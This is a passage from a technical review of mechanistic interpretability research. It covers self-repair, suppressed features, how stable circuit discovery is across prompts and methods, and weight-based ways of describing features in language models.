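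Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings of the dial also predicted the contributions at two settings in between. The size of γ was related to how closely the weights of the two parts line up, which suggests that researchers could look for counterweights without ablating anything. However, the directions had been chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for true and false, and the line held only within the range of normal activations. The results support the explanation for this task but don't show that it covers all self-repair. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, though the two studies measured different things.

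Parts of a model also commonly oppose each other when the model is undisturbed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The reversal grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output. Something a circuit diagram omits may therefore partly cancel a feature's contribution one layer later. GPT-2 repairs itself without showing this pattern, so this kind of correction cannot be the only cause of self-repair.

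### When removing a part changes nothing

When a model still works without a part, self-repair weakens the conclusion that the part is unimportant. The part may be irrelevant, but it may also have a backup, or removing it may have released something that offsets the loss.

Rushing and Nanda think repair does limited damage to circuit analysis. To draw a circuit, researchers need to know whether a part matters, not exactly how much. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they would still stand out even if ablation underestimated their effects. This argument is weaker for borderline parts, and for narrow tasks where the repair is almost complete.

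In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, backup heads compensate when the main heads are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main Name Mover Heads from GPT-2 Small. The logit difference between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. An experimenter who looked only at the logit difference would conclude that the Name Movers hardly matter.

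Backups are even harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based only on these measurements can distinguish them. Their method, CoAx, instead measures each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows.

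The score is the probability that the ranking places a known backup above another head, where 0.5 is chance. CoAx scored 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen because their removal did similar damage, gave 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the Name Movers in particular. Holding the normalisation fixed raised the score to 0.98, so normalisation is not the source of this signal.

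The evidence outside IOI is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared CoAx with a separate measure of repair in 12 tests covering four mechanisms. The two agreed in direction in 11 of them, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The researcher also has to name the main parts before using CoAx, so it can find the backups of a known circuit but not an unknown circuit.

These studies measure repair mostly in the model's answer. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether a model's internal features are restored in the same way. If a later layer repairs the answer but not an intermediate feature, the answer will barely change even though the feature's activation has fallen sharply.

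### Features that matter because they are silent

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives a clear example of suppression. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it can't find a record of him, but when asked about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball".

In the Batkin prompt, a group of "can't answer" features pushes the model towards the apology. These features are on by default because they receive input from features that fire on nearly any conversation between a user and the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. In the Jordan prompt, features for known people and known answers inhibit both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features. The model can name a sport partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive.

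Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 4 from the conversation features. On the Batkin prompt, its total input is 4, so it fires. On the Jordan prompt, a known-person feature and a known-answer feature each contribute −4, so its total input is −4 and its activation is 0.

An attribution graph for "Basketball" leaves all of this out, because a silent feature has outgoing edges of zero and the graph excludes it by default. The graph would show how "Jordan" leads to "Basketball" but not the push towards an apology that the model had to overcome. Ameisen and colleagues can add a silent feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters. But millions of the transcoder's features are silent on any prompt, and adding features by hand gives up one of the method's main benefits, the ability to explore without a hypothesis.

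Studying the weights between features across all prompts can also miss inhibition. Many of these weights are accidental products of superposition. One way to filter them out is to keep only connections between features that are often active together, but this removes effective inhibitors because they keep the other feature silent. If a known-person feature fires on 600 of 1,000 prompts and always silences a "can't answer" feature, the two are never active together, so the filter deletes the connection that explains why the "can't answer" feature is silent on those prompts. A pruned circle detector can lose its inhibition from corners for a similar reason.

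### Pairs of contrasting prompts

Lindsey and colleagues found the silent features by comparing prompts. The method has four steps:

1. Write two prompts that differ mainly in the property of interest, here whether the model knows the person.
2. Record the features that are active on at least one of them.
3. Look for features that are active on one prompt but silent or much weaker on the other.
4. Trace the inputs to those features on both prompts, including the negative ones.

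The researchers then tested the explanation by intervening in the model. When they amplified the known-answer and known-person features on the Batkin prompt, the "can't answer" features stopped activating and the model named a seemingly random sport. Inhibiting the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced hesitant answers such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

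The same circuit may explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some known-person and known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. In the invented example, two inhibitors of −2 each would bring the total to 0 and silence the feature. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly inhibited the recognition features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer.

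On this account, a false answer occurs when suppression happens where it shouldn't, so no feature needs to mark the answer as false. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a consistent result. Among 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder, it found several associated with polite refusals, but the features that best predicted wrong answers concerned topic and phrasing. This is weak evidence that no feature marks false answers, since the autoencoder might have missed one.

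*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separates invented names from real ones but pushes the model away from words of refusal. When asked for the capital of the invented country Norlandia, the model was about to repeat the start of the name. Recognising that a name is unfamiliar and declining to answer are therefore separate steps, and a circuit for one doesn't explain the other. This may be why activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

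Contrasts can also come from the instructions before a question. Anthropic found that a model can normally simplify the square root of 27, but if the instructions cast it as a preschool student, "I don't know" features become more active and it avoids the question. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the contrast comes from inserting a concept into a model's activations. Features that usually precede a "no" then become weaker, and the model's replies become more assertive. The paper presents the link between these two changes as a hypothesis.

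Comparing a pair of prompts reveals only the features that differ between them. A feature suppressed for both Jordan and Batkin will not show up, and a feature that differs may do so for some reason other than whether the model knows the person, such as how common the surname is. Researchers can reduce the second problem by using many pairs, but they still have to guess which contrast matters.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest avoiding this guess by ablating active features and looking for silent ones that are "one ablation away" from firing. This works in the invented Karpathy example, because removing either inhibitor raises the total from 0 to 2, above the threshold. In the Jordan example, removing one inhibitor raises the total only from −4 to 0, and the feature stays silent. Either inhibitor is enough to suppress the feature, as in an OR gate, so the search would have to remove both at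 once.

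## Circuits that differ with the inputs and the search method

Comparing two prompts reveals a suppressed feature only if the researcher picks a suitable pair, and other ways of finding a circuit also depend on the inputs. Hamblin and colleagues, for example, obtained different subcircuits for one vision unit by changing the images. Researchers who study language models typically write a few hundred or a few thousand prompts for a task, search for a circuit on them and present the result as the model's way of doing the task, though it may describe only how the model handles those prompts. If another set of prompts or a second run of the search produces a different circuit, the difference could come from the prompts, the search or the model itself.

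### How a search scores connections

The direct way to measure a connection's importance is to ablate it by substituting its value on an edited prompt, then record how much the model's preference for the right answer changes. Each connection needs its own run, so testing every connection in Pythia-410M, a small open model with about 80,000 connections between its components, takes about 80,000 runs.

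Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores together from a gradient. For one connection,

score = (a − a′) × ∂M/∂a

Here a is the connection's value on the original prompt, a′ is its value on the edited prompt, and M is a measure of the model's preference. As Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) note in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, the method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many connections there are. ActGrad, a similar score that Hamblin and colleagues used to prune vision models, compares each activation with zero instead of with its value on an edited prompt.

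EAP can miss a large effect, as it does with the inputs of an OR gate. Suppose M = 1 − max(0, 1 − a), where a is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the edited one. Replacing the original value of a with the edited one lowers M from 1 to 0, but the EAP score is zero because the gradient at a = 2 is zero.

The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, moves the input from the edited prompt to the original in small steps and averages the gradients at each step. If a rises steadily from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the steps and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct.

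But activations don't always rise steadily. If a rises from 0 to 1 over the first 80% of the steps and from 1 to 2 over the last 20%, the average gradient is 0.8, so EAP-IG gives a score of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, although the true effect is still 1. Wu and colleagues instead use conductance, which weights each gradient by how much the activation changes during that step. In the example, this gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1.

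*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual workflow. After scoring each connection on each prompt, researchers average its scores over all the prompts, rank the connections, and keep the smallest set of top-ranked ones that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%.

The average is where the choice of prompts has its effect. Take an invented sample of 100 prompts and a search that keeps connections with an average score above 0.12 in size:

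| Connection | Scores on single prompts | Average | In the circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 on all 100 | 0.15 | Yes |
| B | 2 on 5 prompts, 0 on the others | 0.10 | No |
| C | 0.6 on 50 prompts, −0.6 on 50 | 0 | No |

The circuit leaves out B, by far the strongest connection on five of the prompts, and C, which has a larger effect than A on every prompt. With ten prompts of the kind that uses B, B's average would rise to 0.2 and the search would include it, even though the model would be the same.

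The circuit found also depends on the edited prompts, because a connection that carries the same value on both versions of a prompt, like the one for positions in the Tracr model, always scores zero.

### Repeating the search on new samples

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) calculated EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the same task. A positive score means that a connection supports the right answer, and a negative score means that it works against it. When GPT-2 did the IOI task, 9.1% of connections had positive scores on some samples and negative scores on others, as did 6.5% when Qwen-2.5 answered multiple-choice questions. The count excludes connections whose average score was almost exactly zero, but weak connections probably still make up much of it, because their signs change most easily.

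Nikankin and colleagues tried filtering out the unstable connections. They drew ten samples with replacement and kept a connection only if the confidence interval around its average score did not include a threshold. They measured how far circuits of different sizes were from the full model. On validation prompts, the filter brought the circuits closer to the model in two of six combinations of model and task, and moved them further away in the other four. For GPT-2 on the IOI task, the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.10. So the connections that the filter removes are not all noise. Some may have real effects that differ from prompt to prompt, like C in the table.

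In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested whether circuits vary because of the gradient approximation. They calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 Small on each IOI prompt, without gradients, and found that these effects also varied greatly between prompts. The approximation adds further noise, and the cut-off then turns small differences in score into different circuits.

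Méloux and colleagues reran the whole search on 100 resampled datasets for each of three tasks, in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In other runs, they rephrased the prompts, changed how strongly they corrupted the input, or replaced the average score with the median. Nearly all of these changes produced substantially different circuits. They recommend treating a circuit as a statistical estimate and reporting how much it varies.

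Studies of this kind usually compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits with 100 connections each and 50 in common have an index of 50/150, or 0.33.

Better scoring removes some of the variation. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 for each of three tasks and ran the search on each sample. Circuits found with conductance overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, at a similar level of faithfulness. They searched each sentence template separately, though, because changing the template had a much larger effect than redrawing the sample.

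### The same task in other words

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small is supposed to work by suppressing the name that appears twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested it on prompts for which this procedure should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy." before John gives away the drink, so that both names appear twice. In a further version, they also added "Mary sat on a bench.", so that "Mary" appears three times. The right answer is still "Mary". The table gives the logit differences:

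| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit found on these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model does worse with each addition, though it still favours the right name by about 8 to 1 when both names are repeated. The original circuit's performance hardly drops, so its faithfulness rises from 0.90 to 1.29 and then to 2.59.

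This apparent robustness comes from the way researchers test circuits. In the circuit, only the second "John" has a path to the heads that detect repetition, because no other word needed one on the original prompts. The test replaces all other paths with averages, which cuts off the repeated "Mary". The circuit therefore always suppresses "John", which is correct on these prompts. In the full model, both repeated names reach these heads, and one of the heads that normally suppress "John" divides its attention about equally between the two names, whereas in the circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary". A researcher who checked only whether the circuit gave the right answer would conclude that it generalises well.

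Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. Both circuits reuse all 26 heads and 110 connections of the original and add connections from the repeated "Mary", 10 in one and 20 in the other. The new circuits reproduce a little under 80% of the model's logit difference. The original study had thus identified heads that the model also uses beyond the original prompts, but its list of connections left out influences that appear only when the wording changes.

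Other evidence on this task also shows that prompt format matters. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a sparse autoencoder feature that looked important because of its average effect over all IOI prompts, but its activations showed that it was involved only in prompts where the repeated name comes first. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly, and the circuits clustered by prompt format.

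Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in subject–verb agreement. They searched GPT-2 Small for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, and the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped heavily within each group and hardly at all between groups. In one case, a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt led the model to favour singular verbs when they used it to intervene on another. Because a task can have any number of templates, they doubt that a circuit for a whole task is attainable.

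They also tried the sparse models that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had trained, to test whether having fewer nonzero weights forces a model to reuse one circuit for every template. Overlap between templates did increase with sparsity, but for one of the two tasks they studied, overlap between different tasks increased about as much. Overlap may have increased simply because the sparse models have fewer parts for a circuit to use.

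### Testing one variant's circuit on another

A transfer test measures how well a circuit found on one kind of prompt reproduces the model's behavior on another, whereas overlap compares lists of connections. Rai and colleagues ran transfer tests on four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads sentences such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what a particular box contains. They wrote 32 variants of the tasks that differ in wording, complexity or subject matter.

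For each variant, they found a circuit on 600 prompts with EAP-IG, keeping the top 5% of connections. They then compared it with the circuits of related variants on 200 new prompts from each variant. A transfer failed if the borrowed circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than the noise in the test prompts could explain. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models:

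| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Counting each direction separately, 172 of the 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Failures can be large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

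A one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism contains the other, or that the two partly overlap. Circuit size can't explain it, since all the circuits were the same size. The search could still cause part of a shortfall, because the noise estimate covers only the choice of test prompts. Repeating the search on new prompts from the same variant would show how large that part is.

Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

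Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can have a high faithfulness score even if it mixes several mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks seem to use different mechanisms. But when they searched on an equal mix of the two sets of prompts, they got a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as each task's own circuit. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit.

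To separate such mixtures, they grouped prompts by which connections had high scores and searched within each group. This cleanly separated prompts for different tasks. For the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in either direction, the groups largely matched the variants. For the other 129 pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently better separated than circuits from random groups.

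### Several circuits that pass the same test

Even with a fixed set of prompts and no sampling, a test may accept more than one circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks small enough to check every possibility. One network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

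The researchers ran every possible circuit with everything else removed and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. For each one, they then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations of its units. XOR can be computed in different ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The 85 circuits averaged about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

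They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for units that behave like its intermediate steps when an experimenter changes them. They tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches in the same network, with at least one for each. This test is stricter because it involves interventions, but it doesn't single out one explanation either.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

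These totals overstate the disagreement between explanations. The search didn't require circuits to be minimal, so it could count both a circuit and a larger one that contains it, though the two hardly conflict. The networks are also tiny, and a completeness test would probably reject many of the circuits. But even a single circuit can have many interpretations, and no test of the circuit alone can fix that.

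Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that uniqueness may not matter to someone who wants an explanation only to predict or control a network. It matters more to someone who wants to know what drives a particular unit, because the same unit can have different roles in two of these explanations.

A circuit that scores better isn't necessarily the true mechanism either. In comparisons by Geng and colleagues, some altered circuits scored higher on faithfulness than a small model's known mechanism but reproduced much less of the model's behaviour.

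### Different circuits with the same function

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for this kind of non-uniqueness in trained language models. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, and should output D. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a control sample that reflected ordinary frequencies. They searched for circuits with ACDC, which removes connections one at a time. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

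The circuits' connections look specialised. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands in every model, and the circuits for rare words were bigger in the four larger models. But repeated searches on the same band also gave very different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, only 21 to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs. Each run's circuit was still as accurate on the other runs' test prompts as on its own, to within about 2%, so the circuits were interchangeable in practice.

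Makou and colleagues then tested whether the connections found for only one band help that band in particular. They started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those unique to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on the other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the band itself. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy.

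They attribute this to redundant connections in the model, like the inputs of an OR gate, where a small difference in word frequency can change which connections the search keeps without changing the mechanism.

Makou and colleagues would have missed this pattern if they had ablated only whole components and not single connections. Ablating whole components is an easier test that also keeps connections the search rejected, and the core common to all conditions was 22 to 85 percentage points more accurate under it.

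To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy from earlier in the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

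### Telling the two readings apart

Two searches may give different circuits because each has fitted its own sample. A circuit may then reflect chance features of that sample, or the model may handle those prompts in a way that it doesn't use for others. Alternatively, the circuits may be different views of one mechanism. Four kinds of observation help to decide between these explanations.

The simplest check is to test a circuit on new prompts of the same kind. A circuit that relies on chance features of its original prompts should do worse on the new ones, while one that describes the model should do about as well. The circuits from Makou and colleagues' repeated searches pass this test, so chance features can't explain much of their accuracy on the copying task.

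Testing a circuit on another kind of prompt shows whether it also applies there. In this test, the copying circuits support the second reading, and the entity-binding circuits for distant positions support the first. These results are compatible because word frequency doesn't change how to solve the copying task, whereas a question about the eighth object may call for a different way of finding it. The test has to compare the circuit with the full model, and not only with the right answer, because the original IOI circuit gave the right answer on altered prompts for a reason that doesn't apply to the model.

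Researchers can also ablate one circuit in the full model and test the model on the prompts that produced the other circuit. Performance should largely survive if the circuits are separate and collapse if they are views of one mechanism. Makou and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test, ablating each circuit and testing the model on the band of prompts that produced it. Accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero in every case. This is evidence against a complete second route like the one in Wang and colleagues' example of two identical circuits, since such a route would have kept the model working. The mechanism could still contain smaller redundancies.

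The last option is to test the full model instead of a circuit. Makou and colleagues ran the model on a prompt from one band and, in one layer, replaced the residual stream at the final position with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output matched the second prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The models therefore seem to store the answer in the same format across bands at that point, though different mechanisms could still produce that format.

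Circuits that share components don't necessarily share a mechanism. Makou and colleagues point out that in Franco and colleagues' IOI circuits, the same head can keep its general role while carrying different signals on different prompt formats.

Most of these tests measure the model's answer, but two circuits that give the same answer can still differ in how strongly they activate a feature in the middle of the network. Makou and colleagues did compare the residual stream inside their circuits with that of the full model and found it very similar, with a median score of at least 0.93 out of 1. But that score summarises the whole residual stream and ignores its overall scale, so one feature could fire much more weakly in one circuit than in another without noticeably changing the score. Checking for this requires recording the feature's activation in each circuit and in the full model on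 the same prompts.

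## Ways of widening the view

Because a circuit found on one set of prompts may not apply to others, researchers use several methods to examine a feature's wider connections. Each involves a trade-off in precision, computation or scope.

### Weights that hold on every prompt

An edge in an attribution graph can include a route along the residual stream that has the same weight on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues calculate this weight from the transcoder alone:

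V = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) · e

Here e is the list of the later feature's input weights. The lists d₁ to dₙ are what one unit of the earlier feature's activation adds to the residual stream in each of the n layers before the later feature reads it. V is also a virtual weight, but it leaves out attention. If V is 0.5, an earlier feature with activation 4 adds 2 to the later feature's total on any text.

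A list of a feature's virtual weights shows all its direct connections at once, which a graph of one prompt can't do. But the list is hard to interpret because of interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with only thousands of dimensions, so nearly every pair has some virtual weight between them. This weight can be large even if the two features never fire together, and then it has no effect. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear link to games.

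One remedy is to study a narrow domain. Researchers ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least 10 of them. Most of the remaining connections between features made sense. "Add" features detect one of the numbers, "lookup table" features detect combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, and "sum" features detect properties of the result.

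The lookup features are there for a mathematical reason. Before the threshold, each number makes its own contribution to a feature's total, so

total(1 + 4) + total(2 + 3) = total(1 + 3) + total(2 + 4)

A feature that reads two numbers directly fires when their separate contributions add up to more than a threshold. The contributions for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together equal those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 together. If the feature fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must therefore also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect "the sum is 5" without intermediate features.

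The other remedy works on all text. It corrects each weight by how often the two features fire together. Ameisen and colleagues call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA = V × E[aᵢ × aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the earlier and later features, and E is the average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the earlier feature's average activation, giving the most weight to places where the later feature fires strongly.

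Suppose feature j fires at 2 on ten tokens, and feature i fires at 3 on eight of them. The fraction is 48 / 20, or 2.4, so a virtual weight of 0.5 gives a TWERA of 1.2. A weight of 5 between features that never fire together gives a TWERA of 0. But a weight of 0.05 gives 1.5 if the earlier feature, i, fires at 30 on all ten tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues found many real cases like the last one, where a tiny weight had a high TWERA. The correction therefore removes interference and also changes which of the remaining connections look important. It handles inhibition badly, as filters based on joint activity generally do.

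The result also depends on the sample of text. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, avoid this dependence with WeightLens, which uses no sample. It keeps only connections whose weights are far larger than the rest, works out which tokens they point to, and runs the model on those tokens to check that they activate the feature. This produced a confirmed description for 58.8% of transcoder features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the others respond to context, which the weights alone do not reveal.

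### Two features for green

Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it most and the words it promotes directly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that look the same by both measures. Each fires on coding text about the colour green, promotes words for green, and is active when the model answers "What is the color of grass?" Inhibiting one of them changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect.

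The two features' strongest downstream connections, ranked by TWERA, explain the difference. The feature that changes the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other connects to features for hex codes, the six-character codes programmers use for colours. The researchers therefore tested this second feature on a prompt asking for the hex value of green, and inhibiting it changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

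They then tested whether this information helps in general. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one feature changes the model's answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely, and the researchers scored the position of the right one:

error = (position − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

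An error of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Error |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus words it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same text, plus downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, an error of 0.457 puts the right feature at an average position of 2.8, and 0.381 puts it at 2.5, where guessing would give 3. The improvement is real but small, and its size is uncertain because there were only ten groups. The researchers ask readers to treat such results as preliminary. The experiment does show clearly that the usual labels give little information about a feature's effect, since Claude did barely better than chance with them.

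### Distant inputs and effects

The usual labels also concentrate on what happens close to the word where a feature fires. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this locality bias in *ADAG*. They picked 128 neurons at random from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced their activations back to the words that caused them. The eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Effects can also be distant. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a predicted word was active at an earlier position in the text.

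They replace the usual labels with attribution profiles, which have two parts:

input attribution of word i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

output contribution to word j = m × ∂(logit of j)/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation and xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents word i at the start of the model. An automatic procedure groups neurons with similar profiles, and language models then describe each group.

Arora and colleagues tested the descriptions on eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question. A second model predicted each group's profile from its description alone. For inputs, the average correlation between predicted and real profiles was 0.77 with the automatic descriptions and 0.78 with an expert's. For outputs, it was 0.81 with the automatic descriptions and 0.65 with the expert's. The comparison is biased towards the automatic method because the researchers kept the best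 of 20 attempts for each group.

Arora and colleagues also ran the whole procedure without human help and ablated the groups it found. Removing most of them had little effect. Removing a group for "Dallas" and "Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, and removing a group that inhibits southern capitals raised it to 98.4%. In another application, the procedure found groups of neurons that affect whether the model gives harmful medical advice. The profiles are only estimates, because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed.

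Golimblevskaia and colleagues take a similar approach to transcoder features with a method called CircuitLens, which works in four steps:

1. Collect text that activates a feature, at all strengths.
2. Trace each activation back through the attention heads, and hide every word that did not contribute to it.
3. Generate 15 more tokens and find which of them the feature influenced.
4. Group the texts by the features and heads that caused the activation, and have a language model describe each group.

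One feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B shows why the output matters. It fires on "on" and certain verbs, which suggests no particular role, but it mainly produces phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". Grouping causes also helped with features that respond to several things. Those in layer 7 had 4.5 groups of causes on average, compared with 1.05 in the first layer.

With 24 million tokens of text, the descriptions were competitive with, and sometimes better than, ones that used only activations from 2.3 billion tokens. The output side of the method takes a lot of compute because each generated token needs a forward and a backward pass. Changing a single feature rarely moved the model's output much in the direction its description implied, whichever method produced the description. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy among features and suggest testing groups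 of them.

### How much of a network one prediction uses

Even a broad description of a feature doesn't show how much of the network the diagram leaves out. Two studies from 2026 measure this for single predictions.

*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) treats each transfer of information from one token to another by one attention head as a separate connection, and also counts the MLP and residual steps as connections. For a 100-token text, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about five million connections. The method works backwards from the prediction, repeatedly adding the connection that makes up the largest share of what its target receives. The researchers then set all other connections to zero and compare the output with the full model's.

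In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely next word. With 1%, the reduced model recovered the words that make up the top 40 to 60% of the probability. Beyond that, each gain required many more connections, increasingly from attention heads in later layers. The smallest sufficient sets drew about 80% of their connections from the earlier layers and overlapped heavily across texts.

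Kervadec and colleagues suggest 0.1% of connections as a rule of thumb for the smallest circuit that can be faithful. For a 100-token text that is about 5,000 connections, far too many to draw. Comparing this with published circuits isn't quite fair, since choosing between two names is easier than finding the right word in the whole vocabulary. The method also ranks connections by size, not by their effect on the output, and a better ranking might need fewer. The number also varies with the text. It was higher for uncertain predictions and rarer words, though the relationship was modest.

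Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, counts components instead of connections and shows how much the counting rule matters. In an invented example, three components add 4, 3 and 2 to a word's logit, and another 2,000 each add or subtract 0.05, for a net contribution of 1. The total is 10, and the three large components supply 90% of it. If the signs are ignored, the contributions add up to 109, and reaching 90% of that takes 1,785 components.

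In a model that Oskin trained with the same design as GPT-2 Small, 53 of 46,080 components typically supplied 90% of the predicted word's logit. When contributions were counted by size, whether positive or negative, the number rose to 23,971. Oskin argues that most of the cancelling contributions come from the model moving and organising information, not from a rival circuit. As evidence, he reports that a search found no components that specifically suppress a competing word. This result concerns words at the output, so it doesn't rule out suppression between features earlier in the model, such as the silencing of the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

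The same cancellation occurs inside the network. About a dozen earlier components typically supply 90% of a neuron's net input, but if signs are ignored, reaching 90% takes many thousands. Removing a neuron's eight strongest sources left it with about a third of its activation, while removing eight random ones changed almost nothing. A short list of sources can therefore explain a neuron's activation on one prompt. The thousands of others cancel on that prompt but may not on another, and the same is true of the 200 small inputs left out of the car detector's diagram.

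To find everything a prediction depends on, Oskin repeated the question for each neuron in the set of 53, then for their sources, and so on until nothing new appeared. The result, which he calls a closure, contained 736 components, or 1.6% of the model. In twelve models trained by other people, the share was between 1 and 3% and didn't grow with model size.

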